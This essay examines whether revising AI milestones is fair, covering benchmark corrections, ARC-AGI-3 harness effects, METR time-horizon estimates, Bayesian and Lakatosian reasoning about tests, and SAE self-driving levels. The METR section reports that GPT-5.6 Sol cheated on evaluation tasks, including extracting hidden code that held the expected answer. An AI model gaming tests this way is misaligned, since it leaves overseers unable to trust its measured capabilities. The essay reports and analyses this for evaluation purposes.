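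When GPT-6 Astra then nearly completed the games, ARC Prize called the result a major milestone in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* but declined to call the model AGI. The post repeats a warning from the launch that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI, and notes that the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize is already considering what to test next, including open-ended innovation. This response is more consistent with the careful statements than with the preview page.

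### Correction: SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath

Finding faults in a benchmark casts doubt on its old scores, while replacing it does not. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024. Each task gives a model a description of a fault in open-source software and the code from before the fault was fixed. The model writes a fix, and hidden automated tests check whether it works. OpenAI had already screened the tasks once. It had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and kept only the sound ones.

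By early 2026 the best scores on SWE-bench Verified were rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other companies to do the same.

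The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required a detail the description never mentioned. In one task the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, so a model that solved the problem with a differently named function would fail. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests covered more than the description did. One task described a single mathematical bug, but its tests also checked the fixes for two others.

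These faults limit the score a model can earn honestly. About 82 of the 500 tasks (16.4%) are faulty, so if nobody could pass them, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and the leading model's 80.9% would be close to the maximum. The maximum could be lower, because nobody audited the other 362 tasks. But o3 could solve most of those, so the 59.4% fault rate among the audited tasks can't be assumed to apply to them.

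Leaked answers inflate scores. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description did not explicitly mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the setting from the software's release notes. All the models OpenAI probed, including ones from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. A score of 80.9% might therefore understate a model's programming skill because of the faulty tests, or overstate it because of the leaks.

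OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but soon withdrew the recommendation. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests were too strict, and others were so lenient that incomplete fixes could pass.

The lower of OpenAI's two counts puts the share of broken tasks at 27.4%, which leaves 72.6% sound. A model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed at least about 56 broken tasks, or 7.7% of the total. Lenient tests, lucky guesses or remembered solutions could explain these passes. Because models can pass broken tasks, removing all of them could lower a model's score as well as raise it.

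The fault here was in the milestone's judge, the automated tests that determine which fixes count. OpenAI abandoned the operational test instead of repairing the judge a second time. The company has an interest in how its own models score, and it picked the tasks for the first audit from those that one of its models had failed, so that audit was more likely to find faults that had lowered scores. But the tasks are public, and anyone can check the examples.

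Epoch AI, a research organisation, corrected its benchmark FrontierMath. The benchmark consists of original mathematics problems, most of which would take a specialist hours. A model submits a short program that produces its answer, and gets one point only if the answer matches the stored one. If the stored answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no point.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human checking, the figure rose to 42%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which describes the corrected set of 12 June. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. In Tier 4, the hardest part, it corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7.

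Tier 4 scores from before and after the correction are not comparable. Suppose a model solves 25 of the 31 problems that Epoch left unchanged and 10 of the 12 that it later corrected. On the old set, the model gets no points for those 10, because the stored answers are wrong, or for the 7 problems that Epoch later removed. It therefore scores 25 out of 50 on the old set and 35 out of 43 on the corrected one.

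- On the old set it scores 25 out of 50, or 50%.
- With the 7 problems removed but nothing corrected, it would score 25 out of 43, or 58%.
- On the corrected set it scores 35 out of 43, or 81%.

The score rises by 31 points although the model's answers stay the same. The actual effect depends on what was wrong with each problem, but Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. It also reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4. Comparing that score with an older model's score on the uncorrected set would overstate Fable 5's improvement, because some of the difference would come from Epoch's corrections.

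Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced that the new version showed a significant increase in AI's mathematical abilities. Running older and newer models on the corrected set could support that claim, but comparing scores on the old set with scores on the corrected set could not. As with SWE-bench, the correction mainly changed the judge, which here was the stored answers. Removing problems also changed the operational test slightly, but the concept stayed the same.

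### One set of games, two harnesses

Even when every task is sound, scores can also differ because of the *harness*, the software a language model needs to play a game. The harness shows the model the screen, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. Before the high scores came, the foundation announced in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper that its official ranking would use only a minimal interface and the same short prompt for every model. It argued that a future AGI would not need help designed for a particular task.

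The paper supports this policy with an experiment in which researchers built harnesses with three of the public games in mind, and the foundation then tested them on the full public set. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. The paper takes this as clear evidence that gains from such harnesses do not carry over to unfamiliar games. But neither game was among the original three, so the harness seems to have helped with one unfamiliar game and not the other. This supports the weaker conclusion that the gains are unreliable.

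In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI criticised the official harness for discarding the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and its brief notes on them, but the oldest moves disappeared once the record grew too long. OpenAI turned on two settings that it also uses in ChatGPT. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

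In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on private games using two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's memory features, which for Astra kept its reasoning and compacted long histories. ARC Prize ran each harness at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
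|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The famous scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best results from each column. At equal effort, the gap ranges from 36 to 80 points. Effort greatly affected scores under the Standard harness but hardly changed them under the adapter, probably because a model that keeps its reasoning doesn't have to work out the game again at every move. The best run with the adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run.

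Only the test conditions changed, since the games, the scoring formula and the model were the same. Astra reached the foundation's threshold of human efficiency with the adapter but not with the Standard harness. A shared interface is better for comparing companies' models, since each company's adapter may give a different amount of help. The adapter better shows what an OpenAI customer would get, and it arguably also allows a fairer comparison with people, who remember what they were thinking a move ago. ARC Prize now reports both results with labels.

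Many news reports were less careful with the labels, comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledged that the outlet had made this mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. Sol's 38.3% is a poor substitute for the 7.8% because it comes from the public games, which are easier than the private ones.

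ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) stated that humans score 100%, which means that people can solve every game, not that everyone does. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them finished. The human standard for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it, which excludes people who gave up. OpenAI estimated that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. If that is roughly right, Astra's result with the adapter is well above an ordinary person's, and even 62.7% might be.

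### One set of attempts, three time horizons

With ARC-AGI-3, the model had to replay the games under the new conditions. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, got three very different results from a single set of attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR's measure is the *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The length is how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. METR gives a model more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, and estimates how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A simple version of such a curve is

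$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person $t$ hours, $h$ is the time horizon, and $b$ is how steeply success falls. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is 50%.

The horizon can be very sensitive to results on the longest tasks. If $b$ is 0.6 and a model completes 40% of the tasks that take a person 16 hours, its horizon is about 8 hours. If it completed 80% of them instead, its horizon would be about 160 hours, which is twenty times as long and far longer than any task in the test.

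GPT-5.6 Sol's results on long tasks were in doubt because it cheated. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. It calculated the horizon in three ways:

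- Counting cheating as failure, which is METR's standard rule, gives 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- Counting cheating as success gives more than 270 hours.

If cheating counts as success, any attempt that gets past the automated scoring is a pass. Under the standard rule, METR can overrule that scoring. The estimates of 11.3 and 270 hours therefore differ in how success is judged. Leaving out the cheating attempts changes the operational test, because several of the longest and most informative tasks drop out. That is why the interval around the 71-hour estimate extends to more than five years of full-time work.

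One advantage of the standard rule is that METR adopted it before seeing Sol's results. The rule also fits the ordinary idea of completing a task, since an employer who asks for a working program does not want a stolen answer key. But the 11.3-hour estimate could be too low, because Sol may have cheated on some tasks it could have solved honestly. It could also be too high if METR missed some of the cheating. The wording of the instructions may also affect the estimate, since METR thinks it can change how often a model cheats.

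Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Instead, it used the long-term trend in AI and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to conclude that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models.

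## When changing the criterion is justified

Unlike METR's rule on cheating, many revisions come only after a system has passed, and people then have to judge them on other grounds than their timing. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) describes the suspicion that people redefine intelligence deliberately, to keep out the most sophisticated AI of the day. It also mentions a more charitable explanation, that people revise their tests because they have come to understand intelligence better. To decide between the two, it helps to write out the accusation as an argument:

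1. Critics said that doing X shows intelligence.
2. A machine now does X.
3. So the critics must call the machine intelligent or be inconsistent.

The conclusion doesn't follow if critics give up the first claim. They can say "we were wrong about X" without being inconsistent, as Hofstadter did when he stopped treating chess as evidence of intelligence. But they need a good reason, and how good it has to be depends on what they meant by "shows".

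### Definition, sufficient condition or evidence

If the critics meant X as a definition of intelligence, they would contradict themselves by accepting that a machine does X but refusing to call it intelligent. Few people have offered such a definition. Even Turing, whose test people often treat as one, said in a 1952 radio broadcast that he did not want to define thinking. If he had to, he could say little more than that it was "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head", according to *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*.

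They might instead have meant that X is a *sufficient condition*, so that anything that does X is intelligent, though some intelligent things may be unable to do X. A single counterexample would refute this, and Ned Block proposed one. His imaginary creature, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* calls Blockhead, has a stored response to everything that could ever happen to it. It could behave like a person for a whole lifetime, yet Block thought it had "all of the intelligence of a toaster". If he was right, behaviour alone can't guarantee intelligence.

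A machine that held a long conversation by looking up whole replies could not physically exist. McDermott calculated in 2014 that a table of responses for a conversation of just 50 exchanges would need about $10^{22278}$ entries, far more than would fit in the observable universe. A real machine that holds a long conversation must therefore be doing something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that there may still be other, physically possible ways to imitate intelligence without having it.

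Or the critics might have meant only that X is *evidence* of intelligence, which later evidence can outweigh. The philosopher James Moor gives the example of a machine that passes the Turing test, after which it emerges that a hidden person was operating it by remote control. Everyone would withdraw the credit, and nobody would call that moving the goalposts. (The second premise is also false in this example, since it was the person who did X.)

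Anyone who accuses a critic of moving the goalposts has to establish which of these claims the critic made, and that can be hard even with a famous text. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing said that success in his imitation game is sufficient for thinking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he meant that success makes intelligence more probable.

### How much a pass is worth as evidence

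Suppose an expert thinks a new system has a 10% chance of being generally capable and is otherwise narrow. She expects 95% of general systems to pass test X, and she assumes only 2% of narrow ones would. Out of 1,000 such systems, 100 would be general, and 95 of those would pass. Of the 900 narrow ones, 18 would pass. So 95 of the 113 passes would come from general systems, and a pass should raise her estimate from 10% to about 84%.

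Now suppose she learns that narrow systems pass X 60% of the time. The number of narrow systems that pass rises from 18 to 540, and only 95 of the 635 passes come from general ones. The same pass now supports an estimate of about 15%. In general, if narrow systems pass at a rate $q$, the probability that a system is general, given that it passed, is

$$P(\text{general} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.95}{0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.90 \times q}.$$

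The expert now thinks much less of the test, though her idea of intelligence has not changed. She has only corrected a mistaken assumption about what narrow systems can do. But she would look just like someone moving the goalposts to an outsider who heard her praise the test before and dismiss it afterwards.

She can't discount the pass entirely, because it still raises her estimate that the machine is general from 10% to 15%. As long as general systems pass more often than narrow ones, a pass should never lower that estimate. A failure would lower it to about 1.4%, because only 5 of the 365 systems that fail would be general. A test that does little to establish general capability can therefore still be good at ruling it out.

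The final estimate also depends heavily on the starting one. A colleague who began at 50% would end at about 61% after the same pass and correction. The two could still disagree about the machine even though both had reasoned properly about the test.

This kind of correction is easy to abuse. A critic could see any machine pass any test, conclude from the pass alone that narrow systems must be able to do X, raise the 2% to 60%, and declare that the result shows almost nothing. The philosopher Tim Maudlin comes close to this in a comment under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, where he writes that language models prove that an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being bigger than the visible universe. The models prove this only if they are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute. Their success can't show that they are unintelligent, though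 Maudlin has other reasons for thinking so.

A finding that 60% of narrow programs pass test X is evidence about the test only if the programs were identified as narrow without using X. For example, researchers might collect 50 programs that handle the usual version of a task but fail when someone alters it in ways that shouldn't matter, and find that 30 of them pass X.

A dispute about analogies shows how this works in practice and how it can go wrong. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" The answer is MNQ, because the last letter moves two places. In 2023 Webb and colleagues reported that language models matched or outperformed the average person on this and other kinds of puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, so that a solver had to count through letters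 in an unfamiliar order. The models did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

Webb and colleagues replied that the altered puzzles also require counting, which the models did badly without extra tools. People also have to keep track of their place in the alphabet, but they can look back at it on the page. If the reply is right, failure on the altered puzzles is poor evidence that the models' abilities are narrow, and a critic who relied on it would set the 60% too high. All these results concern models from 2024 or earlier. Further experiments could settle the dispute, for example by altering the puzzles in a way that needs no counting.

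An altered test can also restore the credit the machine lost. Suppose that, of the systems that passed the original test, 90% of the general ones and 5% of the narrow ones would pass the altered one. The expert who had lowered their estimate to 15% should then raise it to about 76% if the system passes the altered test, and lower it to about 2% if it fails. A critic who proposes such a test and accepts either result takes a risk that a critic who only raises the 60% avoids.

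### Neptune and the epicycles

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a general way to judge people who keep repairing a theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, he held that scientists work in *research programmes*, each with a hard core of ideas that its supporters refuse to give up and auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. A programme is *progressive* if the adjustments lead to new and surprising predictions and some of these come true. It is *degenerating* if they lead to no new predictions, or only to false ones.

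The standard good example is the discovery of Neptune. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where it must be. Johann Galle pointed his telescope there and found it. The supposition could easily have failed, as a similar one did when Mercury also departed from its predicted orbit. Astronomers looked for another planet, but there wasn't one, and Einstein's theory eventually explained the discrepancy.

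The bad example is the epicycle, a small circle added to a planet's path. Astronomers who believed the Earth stood still at the centre of the universe could keep adjusting epicycles to match the planets' observed movements, but the adjustments did not lead them to unexpected discoveries.

*Summits and Goalposts* (2026), a Substack essay, applies the distinction to AI. It was published under the name "Gus", who is probably Joshua August Skorburg, a University of Guelph philosopher who goes by that name and writes about AI on Substack. The essay compares progress in AI to climbing a mountain with false summits, where each apparent peak hides a higher one. Critics who respond to a machine's success with a positive theory, a new test and a new prediction are like the astronomers who found Neptune, while those who only add another reason why the machine doesn't count are like astronomers who added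 epicycles.

The essay's main example of good practice is the ARC-AGI series, because each version specifies in advance what a system should be able to do. The essay even says that a fourth version, which did not yet exist, would not be a case of moving the goalposts. This is too generous, because a new benchmark does not necessarily make a new prediction. Its makers can try it on existing models before they publish it, so it is hardly surprising if those models score badly. A better counterpart to the prediction of Neptune would be to predict something outside the test, for instance that models with low scores will also struggle to learn unfamiliar office software. If they learned it easily, that would be evidence against the theory behind the test.

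The essay also explains how people can discover a criterion they were already using. In a seminar on friendship with chatbots, a student described friends known only through text online. The student realised that they and these friends had always assumed they would meet if one of them travelled nearby, which a chatbot cannot do. It was reasonable to notice this, because the assumption already mattered between people. If a human friend had come within a short drive and said nothing, the other would have been hurt.

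Discoveries can also change a concept itself. The philosopher Barbara Gail Montero points out that physicists once thought of atoms as indivisible, and revised the concept after the discovery of the electron in 1897 and the nucleus in 1911. She expects the concept of consciousness to change similarly, becoming more inclusive as people deal with more sophisticated AI, which may make it easier for a machine to qualify.

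Lakatos's work on mathematics shows where a legitimate revision turns into an empty one. According to Euler's formula, a solid with flat faces has $V - E + F = 2$, where $V$, $E$ and $F$ are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. For a cube, $8 - 12 + 6 = 2$, but for a solid shaped like a picture frame, $16 - 32 + 16 = 0$. A defender of the formula can restrict it to solids without holes, and it remains a substantial claim about them. But if he restricts it to "solids for which the formula holds", it becomes impossible to refute and therefore empty. A critic who defines real intelligence as the kind that machines lack makes the claim that machines lack real intelligence empty in the same way.

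Lakatos's test has been unreliable for reaching final verdicts. In 1974 his student Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, used it to argue that environmental explanations of group differences in IQ were degenerating compared with hereditary ones. Thirteen years later, James Flynn showed that children and grandchildren scored far above their parents and grandparents. Heredity could not explain this rise, which put the environmental programme ahead.

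Paul Feyerabend objected that if scientists must abandon a degenerating programme, they will lose some that would have recovered, but if they may carry on with it, the test rules nothing out. Lakatos replied that he was appraising programmes, not giving advice, but he did ask supporters of a degenerating programme to admit its failures. By that standard, critics of AI may go on believing that no machine is intelligent, provided they admit which of their predictions about machines were wrong.

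### Tests chosen because machines fail them

A critic who wants to protect a conclusion can also search for tasks until he finds some that machines fail. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Robert French suggested questions that would identify a machine in the Turing test, such as whether "Flugly" is a good name for a teddy bear, or whether a pen is better as a weapon than a grand piano is as a wheelbarrow. French thought the answers depended on associations people pick up by living in a culture. But one philosopher, writing in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks "Flugly" would be a terrible name for a teddy bear because it resembles a rude word. Such questions may single out people with unusual backgrounds as well as machines, and neither having an unusual background nor being a machine has much to do with intelligence.

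Building a test from a machine's failures can make it look much less capable than a person who is equally good overall. If a machine and a person each complete 95% of 200 varied tasks, with their failures scattered at random, a critic can publish the machine's 10 failures as a new test and report that it scores 0%, while the person will probably complete nine or ten of them. Someone could also build a test from the person's failures and report the opposite.

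To check for this, the critic can write new tasks of the same kinds and see how the machine does. If the original failures were scattered, the machine will succeed on about 95% of the new tasks. If it keeps failing, he has found a real weakness. Looking for a machine's failures is therefore reasonable, as long as the critic doesn't use the same failures both to design the test and to prove his point.

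No person or machine can do everything, so a determined critic can always find another task that a system fails. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that even a very capable system may sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks, and that such errors don't by themselves disprove general intelligence. A newly discovered failure matters more if it is part of a pattern and the critic can explain why that pattern bears on the original claim.

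### The case for conceding, and the double standard

Some researchers think the criteria should no longer be revised. In early 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in a *Nature* commentary that current language models already have general intelligence "by reasonable standards". According to Erika Johnson's article for the university, they use three levels of evidence. The lowest is adequate conversation. The next is expert performance, such as winning an olympiad gold medal or solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. The researchers argued that the leading models had reached the first two levels and that few humans ever reach the third.

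Chen and his colleagues are right that many critics should make a concession. A critic who once wrote that expert problem-solving across several fields would show general intelligence should now admit that machines have done it, and then either accept that those machines are generally intelligent or explain what was wrong with the criterion. Introducing a new demand without acknowledging the old one would be misleading.

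However, the four also change their own criterion during the argument. The philosopher Daniel Story pointed out under the Daily Nous post that they start by describing general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. When critics object that some of these tasks require a body, the four call this an anthropocentric bias and give the example of Stephen Hawking, whose physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. The example is persuasive about intelligence, but it doesn't show that a system without a body can do nearly everything their opening description requires. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes a similar slip in the commentary, from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence".

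Their strongest charge is that people hold machines to standards most humans fail. Chen says that many people expect AGI to know everything and solve every problem, which no human can do. The commentary also compares the false statements of language models with people's false memories, which nobody takes as proof that people lack intelligence. This is a fair objection to withholding the word "intelligent". But a standard that most people fail is not always a double standard, because the right standard depends on what is being claimed about the machine. Most people would fail an examination in surgery, but it would still be the right one for a machine that was going to perform surgery.

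A double standard can also arise in the conditions of a test. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment that required matching verbs to nouns in nested sentences such as "The dogs that the man near the trees watches bark". Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on the hardest sentences, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than any the people had faced. Lampinen was right to change the test after the models failed it, because the original conditions favored people.

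Maudlin defends a different kind of unequal treatment. A shopper can usually tell by looking that a piece of fruit was grown. If the shopper knows that many people have worked hard to make convincing imitations, looking is no longer enough. Similarly, Maudlin argues, it is reasonable, rather than biased, to infer intelligence from a person's behaviour but not from a computer's similar performance, because we know how engineers built the computer.

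In the terms of the earlier calculation, Maudlin starts with a much higher estimate for a person than for a machine. That is reasonable, and it explains why people credit strangers with intelligence after a short chat. But enough evidence should raise even a low estimate. When another commenter asked whether a language model's results alone could ever be good enough for Maudlin to count it as intelligent, he answered, "No, of course not." The argument about fruit does not support this answer, since a wary shopper can cut the fruit open to check.

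Millière and Rathkopf suggest looking inside a model for a general method. A program that has memorised a huge table of sums is not competent at addition, because it will fail on any sum missing from the table, but one that has learned a general method is, even if people use a different method. On this view, a critic may reasonably ask how a machine does X, but needs to show that its method fails in some cases, not just that it differs from a human's.

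### Questions to ask of a revision

Four questions help distinguish a fair revision from an evasion. The table applies them to two responses to language models' success on letter puzzles in 2023. One is Lewis and Mitchell's real response, and the other comes from an invented critic who wrote in 2022 that solving unfamiliar letter puzzles would show an ability to reason by analogy. After the models succeeded, he said that real analogies require a lifetime of experience.

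| Question | Lewis and Mitchell | The invented critic |
|---|---|---|
| Did the same person set the old criterion? | No, they were testing a claim by Webb and colleagues | Yes, and he had said what a pass would show |
| Is there evidence for the change apart from the pass? | Yes, scores fell when they shuffled the alphabet | No |
| Could the new criterion have favoured the machine? | Yes, the models might have coped with the shuffled alphabet | No, he rules machines out whatever they do |
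| Does the new criterion treat people and machines alike? | Mostly, though the counting may be harder for models | No, people qualify without taking any test |

Lewis and Mitchell's revision is fair even if Webb and colleagues turn out to be right about counting, because a fair revision can still be mistaken. The invented critic could also repair his position by admitting that his 2022 criterion was wrong, describing some puzzles that a solver without a lifetime of experience should fail, and agreeing to give up his new claim if the models solve them.

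## What "self-driving" has been taken to mean

Since the mid-2010s, people have used "self-driving" to describe a car that can go anywhere by itself, a taxi that covers part of one city with nobody at the wheel, and a car whose owner must watch the road the whole time. Two people can therefore agree about what today's cars can do but disagree about whether self-driving cars have arrived. To tell whether someone has changed the criterion, we need to know which meaning they started with.

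### The SAE levels

Engineers and regulators mostly use a six-level scale that SAE International, an organisation that writes vehicle standards, first published in 2014. The current edition is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016. A system's level depends on who drives, who takes over when the system can't continue, and where the system works.

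"Driving" here means the *dynamic driving task*, the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, responding to events and signalling to others. It does not include choosing a destination, so a passenger who only types in an address is not driving. An *automated driving system* is the hardware and software that can do the whole task.

When the system can't keep driving because a part has failed or the car has reached the edge of the area it can handle, a person or the system has to respond. SAE calls this response the *fallback*. If the trip can't continue, the car should reach a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Ideally it parks on the hard shoulder with its hazard lights on, but stopping in its lane can also count.

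The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that drives only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
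| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited domain |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited domain |
| 3 | System | System | A person who is ready to take over | Limited domain |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited domain |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could reasonably drive |

Suppose a car is steering itself through a motorway traffic jam when it comes to a crash it cannot get past. At Level 2, the driver should already be watching and has to steer around the crash. At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat may have been reading, so the system alerts them to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds while they get ready. At Level 4, nobody has to respond, and the system brings the car to a minimal risk condition even if the person is asleep.

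A Level 5 system would do the same without a limited domain, on every road and in all weather in its region of the world that a typically skilled driver could reasonably manage. This is a little less than "anywhere, at any time", since a Level 5 car may pull over in a white-out snowstorm, and its maker may keep it inside the United States for legal or business reasons. But the maker can't exclude a town because the software has trouble there.

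A system at a lower level can be a greater achievement than one at a higher level. SAE International points out that driverless airport shuttles have operated at Level 4 for decades, because they run on fixed, enclosed tracks. A Level 3 system that handles open roads in bad weather needs much better technology than these shuttles do. "The first Level 4 vehicle" would therefore be a poor milestone unless it also specified the operational design domain.

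The levels are also less useful as milestones because they have no operational test. SAE considers it impossible to specify a complete set of tests that would verify a system's level. Instead, the level reflects what the designers intended, and the manufacturer usually assigns it. A car designed for Level 5 remains Level 5 even if it meets one road it can't handle, and a Level 4 prototype remains Level 4 even while a test driver sits ready to intervene. These rules make sense for engineers who need to know what a system is for, but they let a company decide whether it has reached a milestone.

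SAE has openly changed its definitions over time. SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) lists that year's main changes, which included a clearer distinction between Levels 3 and 4 and new terms for support from remote staff. Work on a replacement began in August 2023, according to *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a project page from the German standards organisation DIN. In June 2026, the 2021 edition was still the latest that SAE sold.

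### From driving anywhere to driving in particular cities

Early promises were closer to Level 5. *AGI Has Been Delayed* (Brooks, 2019) quotes several from an article by Victor Luckerson in The Ringer. In 2015 Tesla's CEO, Elon Musk, predicted that its cars would have "complete autonomy" by 2017. In 2016 he predicted that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the following year, and in 2017 he predicted that people could safely sleep in their Teslas in about two years. Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project before it became Waymo, once hoped that driverless cars would be so common by 2020 that his son wouldn't need a driving licence.

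None of these things happened on time, and the services that companies launched were much narrower. In 2019 only 400 pre-approved people could use Waymo's trial in Phoenix. According to Brooks, every experimental autonomous vehicle on public roads in the world still had a safety person on board. Waymo later removed the safety drivers and opened its service to the public, but only in particular cities.

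Waymo also still relies on detailed maps of the places it serves. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (August 2026) that better AI could not fully replace them. Some rivals say the maps are unnecessary.

In SAE's terms, the industry promised something like Level 5 and delivered Level 4 in a limited domain. Starting with one city would be misleading only if a company claimed that this fulfilled the earlier promise.

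In January 2021 Waymo announced in *Why you'll hear us saying fully autonomous driving tech from now on* that it would stop calling its technology "self-driving". It said some carmakers used the term for systems that only assist a driver, which could mislead people into taking their hands off the steering wheel. Waymo didn't name a carmaker, but the best-known example is Tesla, which has long sold a system called Full Self-Driving that the driver has to supervise. Tesla later added "Supervised" to the name. A system that needs constant supervision is at most Level 2, however well it drives.

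Waymo had a good reason to drop "self-driving", but "autonomous" has problems too. Three months after Waymo's change, SAE International recommended against both terms. It noted that people use "self-driving" for cars with no driver present, for cars in which nobody performs the driving task, and for cars in which a system performs any part of it. "Autonomous" can leave unclear whether a vehicle depends on communication with anyone outside it. This matters for robotaxis because they receive remote assistance.

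SAE also considers it wrong to call a Level 4 vehicle "fully automated" if it works only in one city centre. It argues that only a Level 5 car could do everything for someone who cannot drive that an ordinary car does for a driver. Waymo's announcement quoted the head of a charity for blind children, who said that Waymo's service let blind people travel "just as independently as their sighted peers". That may be true inside the service area, but a sighted person with a car can also drive outside it.

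### Predictions and bets

Dated predictions are a good way to find out what people meant by "self-driving", because forecasters have to write down what would count, though some do this much more precisely than others.

In April 2019 Musk predicted that Tesla would have a million cars on the road the next year with self-driving hardware so reliable that "no one needs to pay attention". Luckerson took this to mean Level 5. But passengers in a Level 4 car don't need to pay attention either, and in the words Luckerson quoted, Musk didn't say where the cars could drive. If Tesla had produced a million cars that could drive themselves only on motorways, Musk could have claimed success and Luckerson could have denied it.

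Brooks responded with a much more precise prediction. He proposed to count the Tesla taxis that met three conditions on 31 December 2020:

- They had no human safety driver.
- Members of the public chose the destination and paid.
- They ran on regular streets, among ordinary cars with human drivers.

Brooks predicted that the number would be zero, and it was. Tesla didn't start operating fully driverless taxis until January 2026, according to Understanding Robots (2026), a newsletter whose writer is known as a Tesla sceptic. The result is hard to dispute, because the count was zero and anyone could have checked Brooks's conditions from the pavement or the back seat.

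The same wording would have been harder to apply five years later. When Tesla's driverless service started in Austin, only a handful of its cars in Texas carried passengers with no employee on board. The rest had a human monitor in the passenger seat. A monitor who isn't at the wheel might not be a "safety driver", but Brooks would probably have treated the monitor as one, because elsewhere in the post he objects to any "safety humans in the vehicle".

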